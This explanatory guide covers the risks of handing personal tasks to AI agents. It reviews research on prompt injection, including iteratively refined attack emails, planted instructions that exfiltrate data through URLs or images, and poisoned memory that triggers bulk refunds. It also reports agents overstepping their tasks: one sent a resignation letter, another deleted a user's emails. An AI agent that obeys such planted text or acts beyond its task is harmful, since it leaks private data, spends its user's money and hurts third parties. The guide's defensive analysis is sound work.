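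An attacker can test emails on a private copy of an agent, since OpenClaw is free and anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent. The attacker can then send the victim only the email that worked, instead of a hundred strange emails that the victim might notice. An attacker can also send one email to many people. At a success rate of 0.2%, an email that reaches 100,000 agents would take over about 200 of them.

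Attackers can succeed far more often if they revise their emails after seeing how an agent responds, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) show in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They built an email assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could send messages, though its user had asked only for help with reading. Unrevised hostile emails got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. When a second AI model wrote the emails and revised them based on the assistant's responses, with up to 15 tries in each of three separate runs, the attack worked in 96.7% of cases. The best of these emails were then sent unchanged to assistants built on other models, and succeeded 63.3% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. The second model had access to the assistant's standing instructions, which a real attacker might have to guess.

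Contests with human attackers also suggest that attacks that work on one model can work on others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's public contests, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models and that attackers broke all 50 agents tested.

How often attacks on a model succeed also depends heavily on the job. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's figures, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Meta's tests of web research, on a small set of 30 difficult cases, single attempts succeeded 4.0% of the time against Opus 4.6, 30.7% against GPT-5.4, 63.3% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.3% against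 Muse Spark. The work of a personal agent that reads web pages and clicks through shops is more like these two tasks than the coding one.

Meta tested Muse Spark without the safeguards of a finished product, so its rates don't describe the later Muse agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also replaced the three rival models. Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. Neither result covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and an attack success rate that is low on one attempt may not stay low over a hundred.

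### Whether the weakness can be removed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training will completely prevent outsiders from taking control of an agent. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. A good assistant would process the refund if the approval is real, but doing so would complete a fraud if it isn't. An agent that can't check the claim receives the same text in both cases, so it must be equally likely to pay in both. If it pays with probability q, the fraud succeeds with probability q, and an honest claimant goes unpaid with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces fraud only by leaving more honest claimants unpaid.

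On this view, much of the work on prompt injection is misdirected. Developers look for commands hidden in emails and web pages, but the refund email needs only a false statement, not an unusual command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection filters on thousands of paired emails that differed only in whether one clause falsely claimed authority. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. They were unlikely to do well because they saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but that is the limitation the researchers wanted to expose.

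The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show there will always be claims it cannot check. A mail system can verify a sender's identity with a digital signature, and the agent can look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each kind of check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing others. That seems right for an agent that handles a whole inbox, but it is less convincing for an agent with one narrow job, where the claims that matter may be few enough to check.

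Training can also help considerably, though imperfectly. When the researchers told their attacking model to use only persuasion, without false evidence of permission, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but often succeeded against the older GPT-5.2. Clearer instructions helped too. In tests with no attacker, GPT-5.4 sent outsiders unauthorised messages in 34% of cases, but sent none once the user said that such messages needed approval. Progress is uneven, however. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, despite its success on the injection benchmark, accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

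Human assistants can also fall for a fraudulent refund email, and companies employ them anyway. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent, unlike a person, can be copied exactly. A fraudster can test emails on a copy and then use one that works to deceive thousands of agents.

The proof concerns what the agent decides, and other software can still limit its actions. In the email experiment, the user wanted help reading email, but the assistant could also send it. With read-only access to the mailbox and no browser or other way to send information out, the assistant could still have been misled by the same emails into giving the user a false summary, but no message would have left the account. An agent that handles refunds needs the power to pay, so it still faces the dilemma whenever a claim can't be checked.

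## What makes a task safe to leave unguarded

A hostile email can mislead an agent, so the danger of a task depends heavily on which kinds of access the agent holds at once. There are two rules of thumb for which combinations to avoid, but both deal with attackers. A user should also consider how much damage an ordinary mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who it would hurt.

### The lethal trifecta

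In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent three capabilities together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction to send them private data, and follow it. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

An inbox combines private data with untrusted content. In Willison's example, a friendly email contains instructions for the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to another address and then delete them. Leaks can be easy to overlook because an agent can send data out by loading an image as well as by opening a web page. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison discusses a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let the agent email its own user without approval. Those messages could include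 images hosted on an outside server, and opening a message could send that server links to the user's private files.

Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products whose vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers "very much a failing grade" in security. But the trifecta covers only data theft, as he later pointed out in *Prompt injection* (2025). If a malicious web page causes an agent to buy gift cards or delete files, the user is harmed even though no data has leaked.

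### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills that gap. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's developers argue, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by placing an order or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta modeled the rule partly on a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). Under that guideline, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

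Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can work. Removing any one property blocks the attack, but the user loses something different in each case.

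Without untrusted input, Email-Bot reads only messages from people the user trusts, such as close friends, but can still send replies on its own. Spam never reaches the model. Deciding whom to trust is difficult, however. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that attackers often break into real accounts and write to the owner's contacts. The filter would also have to cover old mail, since a hostile message may have been in the archive for months.

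Without sensitive access, Email-Bot can read anything and write to anyone, but it works in a test environment with no real mail. An attacker who takes it over gains nothing of value, though an email assistant isn't much use if it can't see the user's email. Removing sensitive access suits web research much better. Meta's example is a browsing assistant that runs without saved logins and knows little about the user beyond the request.

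In the last version, Email-Bot reads all the mail, including spam, but can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The spam may still sway the model, but the user's mail never reaches the attacker. Evoke Security objects that approval shifts the burden to the user. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't apply to a stricter version in which the agent can write drafts but not send them. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, calls drafts-only "an excellent default" for a personal agent that handles email and reads web search results. Clinton is deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which sells such agents.

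Meta counts the properties separately for each session, which works badly for agents with memory. An agent could read the open web in one session without access to private data, then work in the user's bank account in the next without access to the web. Each session has only two of the properties, but a poisoned note from the first would carry the attacker's words into the second. The rule works only if notes made while reading untrusted content count as untrusted input whenever the agent loads them.

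Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent combining untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's sensitive systems include any system that matters to the user's security. Under that definition, an agent without sensitive access can change things only where little is at stake. Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it can still be hard to decide which systems are sensitive. A prepaid card with $60 on it probably isn't a sensitive system for most people, while a card with a $6,000 limit is, and the rule doesn't make clear how to classify the cards in between.

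Meta acknowledges other limits. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, made-up facts, excessive privileges, the spread of spam, or milder results of prompt injection such as a misleading answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also suits some popular uses poorly, such as background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

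Mistakes are the largest of these gaps. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails without any attacker, and it could have done so even if every message in the inbox had come from a friend. One of Clinton's own cases casts doubt on his claim that the "agent-specific risk" is near zero for an agent that takes in no untrusted content. Anthropic runs an agent that helps with security incidents and reads only internal logs and chat. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had joined, the agent did something nobody had planned for and asked a second agent to write a repair to the company's software. No harm followed because a person reviewed the repair before it went live.

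### A harmless request with a card and an inbox

The trifecta and the Rule of Two both concern what an agent can do, regardless of what the user asks for. If they are right, an agent with access to a payment card and an inbox is unsafe once it reads hostile content, even if its task is trivial.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration that comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained a language model to find ways of hijacking the company's browser agent. This model planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its instructions as genuine, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

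The request was narrow and harmless, and the task hardly required access to the inbox. An agent that could edit the automatic reply but not read or send mail would not have seen the hostile email and could not have sent the resignation. Limiting the agent to a list of trusted recipients would probably not have helped, because the user's chief executive would be on it.

Unlike a criminal, OpenAI's attacker could simulate the agent's response to each draft attack and see reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. OpenAI also retrained the agent afterwards. The demonstration therefore shows that a harmless request can end this way, but not how often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a success rate for another attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting told the assistant to find an employee's name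 and address and submit them to a website. In tests, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. Neither attack involved a payment card, but an agent with one could have received instructions to spend money in the same way.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the uncertainty is larger because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. The models were running in "auto mode", in which an automatic check can block the agent's actions, so the result is encouraging for agents with a guardrail but much weaker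 evidence about agents without one. Willison would like more independent confirmation and suggests that a malicious software package might still get through.

So a harmless request does not make such an agent safe. Hostile text could make the agent misuse anything it has access to, so the possible damage is limited only by that access. This does not mean that harm is likely on any one errand, because the strongest current models resist most hostile text. The request also affects the odds. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since wide latitude makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. According to *ASTELD* (2026), which draws on a Microsoft security analysis, OpenClaw's design includes the whole trifecta, so its owners face the problem on almost every errand.

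### Worst-case loss and the chance to undo it

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends first on how bad the worst outcome could be. Clinton estimates this as scope multiplied by severity, asking for example whether an incident would reach one file or the whole organisation. For the agent that handles security incidents, the worst outcome his team could construct was some mildly sensitive log entries appearing in a private channel. He advises basing limits on what the agent can access, not on what people believe the model can do, because a new model may find new uses for the same access. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service clerk who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to sometimes fool the clerk, so its software caps the refund amount.

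A loss matters less when it is easy to undo. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility, scope of actions and autonomy among the main factors in an agent's risk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and recommends stricter control over irreversible actions. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, a chatbot's user can notice a wrong answer and ignore it, whereas an agent may already have acted on it.

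*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan, measures an action's reversibility by the total cost of the steps needed to get back to the situation before it. In the paper's shopping example, every step counts as one unit, except returning a shipped item, which counts as ten. Undoing an addition to the basket takes one unit. Undoing an order takes at least three units if the item has not shipped, because the agent has to cancel the order, search for the item again and put it back in the basket, and at least 12 if it has shipped. A shopper who only wants the money back could stop after the cancellation (one unit) or the return (ten units).

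The worst-case cost in this example has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable every time the agent tries to put it back. The units are invented, but the difference between the best and worst cases also matters in real shops, where a promise of free returns usually describes the best case. Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent may act alone when the worst-case cost of undoing an action is known and small, and should otherwise ask a person.

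Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom to allow in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act alone |
| Restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the authority to put it back, and no outsider who saw the change | Act, then notify |
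| Compensable | A known further step with a limited cost | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as with a disclosure | Never act alone |

An edit to a private document with a version history is restorable. An order the shop will take back for a fixed fee is compensable, and sending a private letter to a stranger is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats opening a web page as a possible disclosure once the agent has read private data, unless the operator has approved the destination, so reading may not always belong in the top row.

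They argue that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. When they undid an agent's edit by restoring the earlier version of a text file, they also erased everything a second person had written since. People may also disagree about how to classify a tool. Sufi rated 148 tools with help from an AI model and agreed with the project's draft ratings on only 75. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were stricter than the draft.

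Actions can often be undone only for a limited time. An order is easy to cancel until it ships, so a user who sees the confirmation within the hour is much better off than one who learns of the order when it arrives. Clinton cites a finding that organisations take an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and argues that agents work far too fast for a response measured in days. Few people keep a security log at home, so they will notice if the wrong groceries arrive but may never learn that a stranger received their letters. Mistakes are easier to notice when the agent's actions are easy to tell apart from the user's own. A separate card does this for purchases, since its statement lists only what the agent bought.

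A task that puts other people at risk needs a stricter standard than the user's own willingness to take a chance, because those people never agreed to the risk. An inbox contains other people's news and addresses, and Meta warns that a hijacked agent could send phishing messages to its user's friends. Users can reasonably risk $60 of their own money to save 15 minutes, but they are less justified in risking a friend's medical news, because they get the saved time and the friend bears the loss.

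### Comparing the likely loss with the time saved

A simple formula gives the average loss to expect each time an agent does a task:

Expected loss = (chance of an error × cost of the error) + (chance of a successful attack × cost of the attack)

By this calculation, leaving the task to the agent is worthwhile if the expected loss is smaller than the value of the time saved. The table compares a $60 grocery reorder with a $5,000 bank transfer to a builder. All the inputs are assumptions, including a value of $20 an hour for the user's time.

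| | $60 grocery reorder | $5,000 bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% | 1% |
| Average cost of an error | $20 | $2,500 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $60 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.21 | $25.50 |
| Value of time saved | $5 (15 minutes) | $2 (6 minutes) |

The expected benefit of working without guardrails is well above the expected loss for the groceries and far below it for the transfer, even though both have a 1% chance of error. The transfer would break even only if its chance of error fell to 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

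The $60 loss from a successful attack assumes that the agent can't spend or expose anything more. If the agent also has access to the user's main card and inbox, and a successful attack would cost the user $5,000, the expected loss on the groceries rises from $0.21 to $0.70.

Instead of doing the job by hand, the user can check the agent's transfer. A 30-second check costs about 17 cents of the user's time and, if it catches half of the errors, saves $12.50 on average. So a task that looks worthwhile without a guardrail may be more worthwhile with one.

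Small chances also add up when an agent works every day. If something has a 1% chance of going wrong each day, and the days are independent, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%. With a daily chance of 0.01%, it is about 3.6%. A high chance of eventual failure matters only if the failure would cause a large loss. On the assumptions above, someone whose agent reorders groceries weekly has about a 41% chance of at least one wrong order in a year, but should expect to lose only about $11 while saving $260 worth of time.

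### Where the average misleads

The formula treats the chance of an attack and the harm it would cause as independent, but attackers prefer valuable targets. Raising an agent's spending power from $60 to $5,000 is therefore likely to increase both. OpenAI acknowledges that its browser agent becomes a more attractive target as it becomes more useful. Published attack success rates can't be used as the chance of an attack, because they measure how often an attack works once the agent has read it, not how often an agent encounters one.

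Willison rejects treating attacks like ordinary faults, which happen without anyone trying to cause them. He discusses an article in The Economist that compares AI developers with Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. He agrees that language models are similarly unpredictable, but argues that if a defence fails 1% of the time, an attacker will find the attack that gets through.

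The average loss can also be small even when a few users lose a lot. A 0.01% chance of losing $5,000 has an expected cost of 50 cents, but in practice about one user in 10,000 loses $5,000 and the rest lose nothing. Someone with $6,000 in savings may reasonably refuse a risk that a richer person would accept. If a million people each have an agent run one such errand a week, about 100 of them will lose the money every week, so a risk that looks negligible to each user is a regular event for the company that runs the agents. It makes sense to first rule out any access that could lose a user more than they can afford, and then use the average loss as a reasonable guide to the remaining risks.

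Privacy fits the formula worst, because there is no agreed price for it and the harm from a leak may come years later. A user who can't name a figure may leave the harm out, which treats it as zero. Waghmare and Sufi avoid the pricing problem with a fixed rule. An operator can move an action to a milder class if they record a reason, but never if the action discloses information. A user can similarly decide that an agent may never access certain information, however much time that access would save.

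## Common tasks, sorted by risk

Most people decide what to delegate one task at a time, so this section looks at what each common task would put at risk. Suppose a user has given an agent a mailbox it can read and send from, a calendar, a folder of files, a browser signed in to several shops with a card on file, and online banking. The agent has no guardrails, so it can use any of this during any task. The first table shows how much of that access each of 13 common tasks involves.

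| Task | What the agent reads | Private data it needs | What it changes | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising saved documents | Files the user picks | The contents of those files | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Comparing prices | Shop pages and reviews | None, or a postcode | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Summarising new email | Messages from anyone | The new messages | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
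| Drafting replies | Messages from anyone | The conversation so far | The drafts folder | Yes |
| Arranging meetings | Invitations and the calendar | Free times, guests' addresses | Calendar entries and invitations | Mostly, though guests have seen them |
| Reordering household goods | Shop pages, past orders | Delivery address | A small order and payment | Usually, until it ships |
| Booking refundable travel | Travel sites | Names, dates, perhaps passport details | A booking and payment | Until the deadline |
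| Paying a known bill | The bill | Customer number | A payment to a company | Sometimes, and slowly |
| Sending replies | Messages from anyone | The conversation so far | A message in the user's name | No |
| Booking non-refundable travel | Travel sites | Names, dates, perhaps passport details | A booking and payment | Only at a high cost, if at all |
| Issuing refunds | Customers' messages, order records | Customers' details | Money leaves the business | Only if the customer pays it back |
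| Submitting tax or health forms | Personal records, the form | Income, health or identity details | An official record | The user can correct it but not unsend it |
| Moving money between accounts | Bank pages | Account details and balances | Where the money is | Easily between the user's own accounts, rarely once a stranger has it |

Most of these tasks need far less than the agent has. Comparing prices needs almost no private data, but this agent could read the user's mail or spend the user's money while doing it. Connecting several sources of personal information can multiply the risks "substantially", according to Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?*

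The second table gives a verdict on each task for this fully connected agent, and the smallest guardrail that would change that verdict. For the first four tasks, the user only has to remove access that the task doesn't need. For the others, the user has to remove that access and also add the guardrail shown, because a guardrail such as a spending limit on a card doesn't protect the user's email. In the last column, "tests" means researchers or a company have made agents fail in the relevant way, and "reasoning" means the verdict follows from what the access allows.

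| Task | Unguarded agent | Smallest guardrail that changes the verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising saved documents | Safe if the user wrote them all | For other people's files, no way to send anything out | Reasoning |
| Comparing prices | Unsafe | A browser with no logins and no other accounts connected | Tests |
| Summarising new email | Unsafe | Read-only mail and no browser | Tests |
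| Drafting replies | Unsafe | Permission to draft but not send, and no browser | Tests |
| Arranging meetings | Unsafe | The user approves each invitation | Reasoning |
| Reordering household goods | Disputed | A capped card that works only at the usual shop | Both |
| Booking refundable travel | Unsafe | A capped card and an alert for every booking | Reasoning |
| Paying a known bill | Unsafe | A payee and maximum amount fixed with the bank | Reasoning |
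| Sending replies | Unsafe | The user approves each message | Tests |
| Booking non-refundable travel | Unsafe | The user approves the dates, names and total | Reasoning |
| Issuing refunds | Unsafe | A cap, with a second person's approval above it | Tests |
| Submitting tax or health forms | Unsafe | The user checks and submits the form | Reasoning |
| Moving money between accounts | Unsafe | The user approves each transfer in the bank's own app | Reasoning |

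The tests provide much stronger evidence that the dangers exist than that the safeguards work. This matters little for access limits, which hold whatever the model produces. Approvals work only if people read the requests, so the verdicts that depend on approval are less certain.

### Why similar tasks get different verdicts

An agent that can draft replies needs only one more permission to send them, but sending is riskier. The user reads a draft before anyone else does, whereas an agent that sends its own replies can disclose details the recipient should never have had, and a follow-up email can't undo that. Guo and colleagues saw such a disclosure in the update about a job candidate.

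Scheduling meetings carries some risk, even though the user can cancel them. A calendar may contain invitations from strangers, and each invitation the agent sends takes up someone else's time. IMDA suggests using separate agents with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding, so that an attacker who hijacks one doesn't gain the other's access.

A refundable booking is safer than a non-refundable one only if the user checks it before the cancellation deadline. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes a reporter's test of Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent. The reporter wanted direct flights, no budget airlines and dates that fitted around the children's college terms, and left Operator to find the college calendars itself. An agent that uses last year's calendar can book a valid flight in the wrong week. Agents can also mistake a non-refundable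 fare for a refundable one, so the alert should include the cancellation terms.

The best guardrail for a known bill is a regular payment arranged with the bank, which fixes who gets the money and makes the agent almost unnecessary. An agent that pays from emailed invoices adds the risk that a fraudster will send it new account details. An agent would be more useful for telling the user that this month's bill is unusually high.

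In the live OpenClaw tests, a false memory was enough to make an agent refund a business's customers in bulk without asking. The payments company Stripe has a control that would interrupt this. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that an administrator can require a second person to approve refunds, subscription cancellations and bank account changes. Stripe holds the action until a designated reviewer decides, and discards it if the reviewer says no. Because the rule is set in Stripe's system, an agent with a false memory can't remove it unless the owner has given the agent administrator access.

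Anthropic suggests form-filling as a simple first task for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model click and type on web pages. That seems reasonable for a library card application. A tax return or medical form contains much more sensitive information, and the person who signs it usually has to vouch for its accuracy. The agent can still do most of the typing if the user supplies the figures, reads the result and submits the form. Anthropic also recommends using the extension in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which in practice rules out many official forms.

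### Summarising new email

Summarizing email carries some risk even when the user only wants something to read, because anyone who knows the user's email address can send text that the agent will read.

Suppose the user asks what came in overnight, and one of 40 messages is a fake delivery notice. Below the tracking number is an instruction to find the latest bank statement and open a web address with the balance added to the end. An agent with full access could search the old mail, open the address, and then write a good summary of all 40 messages, leaving the user with no reason to suspect anything. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Fortune (2025) in a discussion of OpenAI's Atlas browser that if attackers can trick an assistant that has your data and privileges, "it is as if you were tricked".

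An agent that can read email and use a browser may also be able to get into accounts the user never connected to it, because many websites let customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) suggests that agents have been especially weak against this type of theft. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser, it ignored planted instructions in 95% of a set of cases that testers had found by attacking it. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data, as the fake delivery notice does. OpenAI tested the model without the product's other defences and has since replaced the model, so these rates are out of date. Agents may still be worse at resisting thefts that require them to fetch data, because fetching a bank statement for a thief takes the same steps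 as fetching one for the user.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off so that attackers could not extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user. OpenAI is less careful with memory now, because Dots share ChatGPT's memories.

Some ordinary requests still involve the whole dangerous combination. In its help pages for the cloud browser, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to track a package using a connected email account and a public tracking page. The agent has to read a message that a stranger may have written, take a number or link from it, and open a web page. By default, the browser prompts the user before each new site, which gives an attentive user a chance to stop the agent from opening a strange address. If the user copies the tracking number into the request instead, the agent doesn't need access to the mailbox.

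The smallest reliable guardrail is to let the agent read mail but not send it or use a browser. The software that displays the summary should also not load images from outside servers. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar setting, "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read from a connected app without asking but requires it to ask before it changes anything. The setting doesn't alter the permission the user has already granted at the mail provider. If that permission includes sending, only ChatGPT's own software stops the agent from sending mail without asking. Read-only permission from the provider is stronger because the provider enforces it.

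A hostile email can still corrupt the summary. It might make the agent report that the bank has a new telephone number, and the user might ring it. A user should therefore trust a phone number or link in a summary no more than one in the original email. Owners of OpenClaw also face a privacy risk because they usually connect it to an outside company's model. IMDA points out that their emails and files may go to that company automatically, without the owners realising.

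### Comparing prices without any logins

An agent that compares prices also reads text from strangers, and giving it a full set of logins is unsafe for the same reason as with the email agent. But in this case the user can remove nearly all of the danger without making the agent less useful.

Suppose the agent runs in a fresh browser with no logins, saved card, connected apps or memory of the user, and is told only to "find the cheapest 1.7-litre kettle with at least four stars." Instructions planted in a product review could still hijack it. The attacker would then control a browser that can open only public web pages, which they could already open themselves, and would learn that someone is shopping for a kettle.

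*Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which has since been retired. In this mode, the agent used no existing cookies and was not signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. OpenAI said this reduced the risk of attackers reaching the user's data or acting as the user. The current cloud browser may still be signed in from an earlier task, so the user should clear its data before asking for a price comparison.

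The remaining risk is a poor answer, as when GPT-4.1 overlooked cheaper products in the mock shop. If the agent recommends a kettle that costs $3 more than the cheapest, the user loses $3. Recommending a fake shop is more serious, because the user may pay it. The agent cannot make that payment itself, so the user can still look the shop up first.

Users can also reveal more than necessary in the request itself, so they should leave out details such as the divorce in the test-strip example.

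Many errands on OpenAI's list of examples carry little risk, including checking whether a restaurant has a table and finding flights for given dates. Contacting businesses for quotes through public forms, also on the list, is riskier because the agent has to give each business a name and a phone number or email address, which the user can't take back. A user who doesn't want calls from these businesses could supply a spare email address instead of a phone number.

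Larger jobs can be divided the same way. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, published in December 2026, Amanda Caswell sees a big difference between letting AI find a better deal on her internet bill and letting it sign her up with a new provider. The search needs only her current price and speed, which she could type in. The AARP reporter likewise had Operator search for a laptop, flights and groceries, but stopped each test before supplying any login or card details. Searching accounts for most of the time an agent saves on shopping, so someone who delegates only that part still gets much of the benefit.

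### Small repeat purchases

People disagree most about small repeat purchases, such as coffee, nappies or printer ink. Andrew Lee, founder of the AI company Tasklet, told CBS News that agents are fully capable of shopping but that it is "not a good thing to use these systems for — yet". He finds agents hard to trust and prefers to control where his money goes. Bretton Auerbach, another technology founder, warned in the same CBS story that criminals can lure agents into handing over a customer's personal information.

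By contrast, a repeat purchase leaves the agent little to decide because the user has already chosen the product and the shop. The likely loss is also small. Under the rough assumptions given earlier for a grocery order, the time saved is worth far more than the expected loss.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post reported that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. This is a good reason not to let an agent shop with an ordinary card. It also shows how little such a mistake can cost, and a $15 spending limit would have prevented it.

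Guardrails answer Auerbach's objection but not Lee's. A one-time card number and a browser signed in to a single shop leave a criminal little to steal. Muse already pays with one-time cards issued by the Link wallet, and Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* reports that Link's purchase protections can include free returns and cover for some lost or damaged items. Lee wants to decide for himself where his money goes, and a person can hold that preference even if the agent never makes a mistake.

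The case for letting agents make these purchases without guardrails has three weaknesses. The first is that items may be out of stock. During AARP's grocery test, the supermarket had run out of the ice cream on the list, and Operator asked whether it could substitute another brand of plant-based hot dogs. An agent that doesn't ask may replace a nut-free biscuit with one that contains nuts, and a refund can't undo an allergic reaction. A user with allergies should forbid substitutions, preferably through the shop's own settings.

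Repeated purchases are another risk. If a card's only limit is $60 per purchase, an agent that misreads its own notes and reorders $60 of coffee every day could spend $1,800 in a month. The user also needs a limit on total spending.

A spending cap on the agent's separate card doesn't apply if the agent pays with the card saved in the user's shop account. It can do this once it signs in to see past orders. The user can prevent this by deleting the saved card or giving the agent its own shop account.

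Once those gaps are closed, small repeat purchases seem safe enough to leave to an agent if the user could easily afford to lose the monthly limit. This conclusion rests mainly on reasoning, because shopping tests have measured how often agents choose badly, but not how often an agent with a capped card and a fixed list wastes real money over a year. The companies remain cautious, and both Muse and dots ask before they complete a purchase.

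### Bank transfers

Moving $500 from a current account into savings is one of the easiest actions to undo, because the user can move it back. It is still last in the table because an online banking login that allows this transfer usually also allows a payment to a stranger. If a bank offered permission to move money only among the customer's own accounts, a hijacked agent could cause an overdraft or a missed bill but could not steal anything, and the verdict would be much milder.

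A bank's own checks offer less protection when an agent has broad access. Many banks send a one-time code before a payment to someone new. If the code arrives in a mailbox the agent can read, the agent can enter it without involving the customer.

OpenAI at first trained its agents to refuse transfers. In its tests, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. This was worse than the older Operator, which refused 92% when it ran on GPT-4o and 98% when it ran on o3. If each request had an independent 11% chance of getting past the refusal, someone who asked ten times would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. OpenAI had other protections too, such as pausing the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. But the refusal rates show that training an agent to refuse transfers is less reliable than not giving it a bank login.

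OpenAI has changed its approach with dots, and the user must take over to transfer money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of its help pages, lists a ChatGPT feature called Finances that still lets people in the US connect their accounts and review spending, balances and subscriptions. Reading about money and moving it are thus separate permissions, as they should be. But bank statements are private, and a user who connects them should not let the same agent browse the open web.

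An agent can prepare a transfer by working out the amount and writing the reference. The user should get the account number from a separate source, such as an earlier payment or a call to a phone number they already had. An emailed invoice may come from a fraudster, and a user approving the transfer in the bank's app would then see the same false account number that misled the agent.

### Where companies and experts draw the line

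The companies that sell these agents agree with most of the verdicts on actions. OpenAI's list of actions that may need extra review in ChatGPT's connected apps includes sending a message or invitation, editing or deleting a file, changing security settings, buying something, and sharing sensitive personal information. Muse's approval rule for emails and purchases also matches the verdicts, although Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse does some "low-risk" tasks without approval. For xAI's agent, Grok Bot, the company's *Approvals, security, and privacy* recommends explicit limits on sending messages, publishing, making purchases, transferring money, deleting things, changing permissions, and accepting legal terms.

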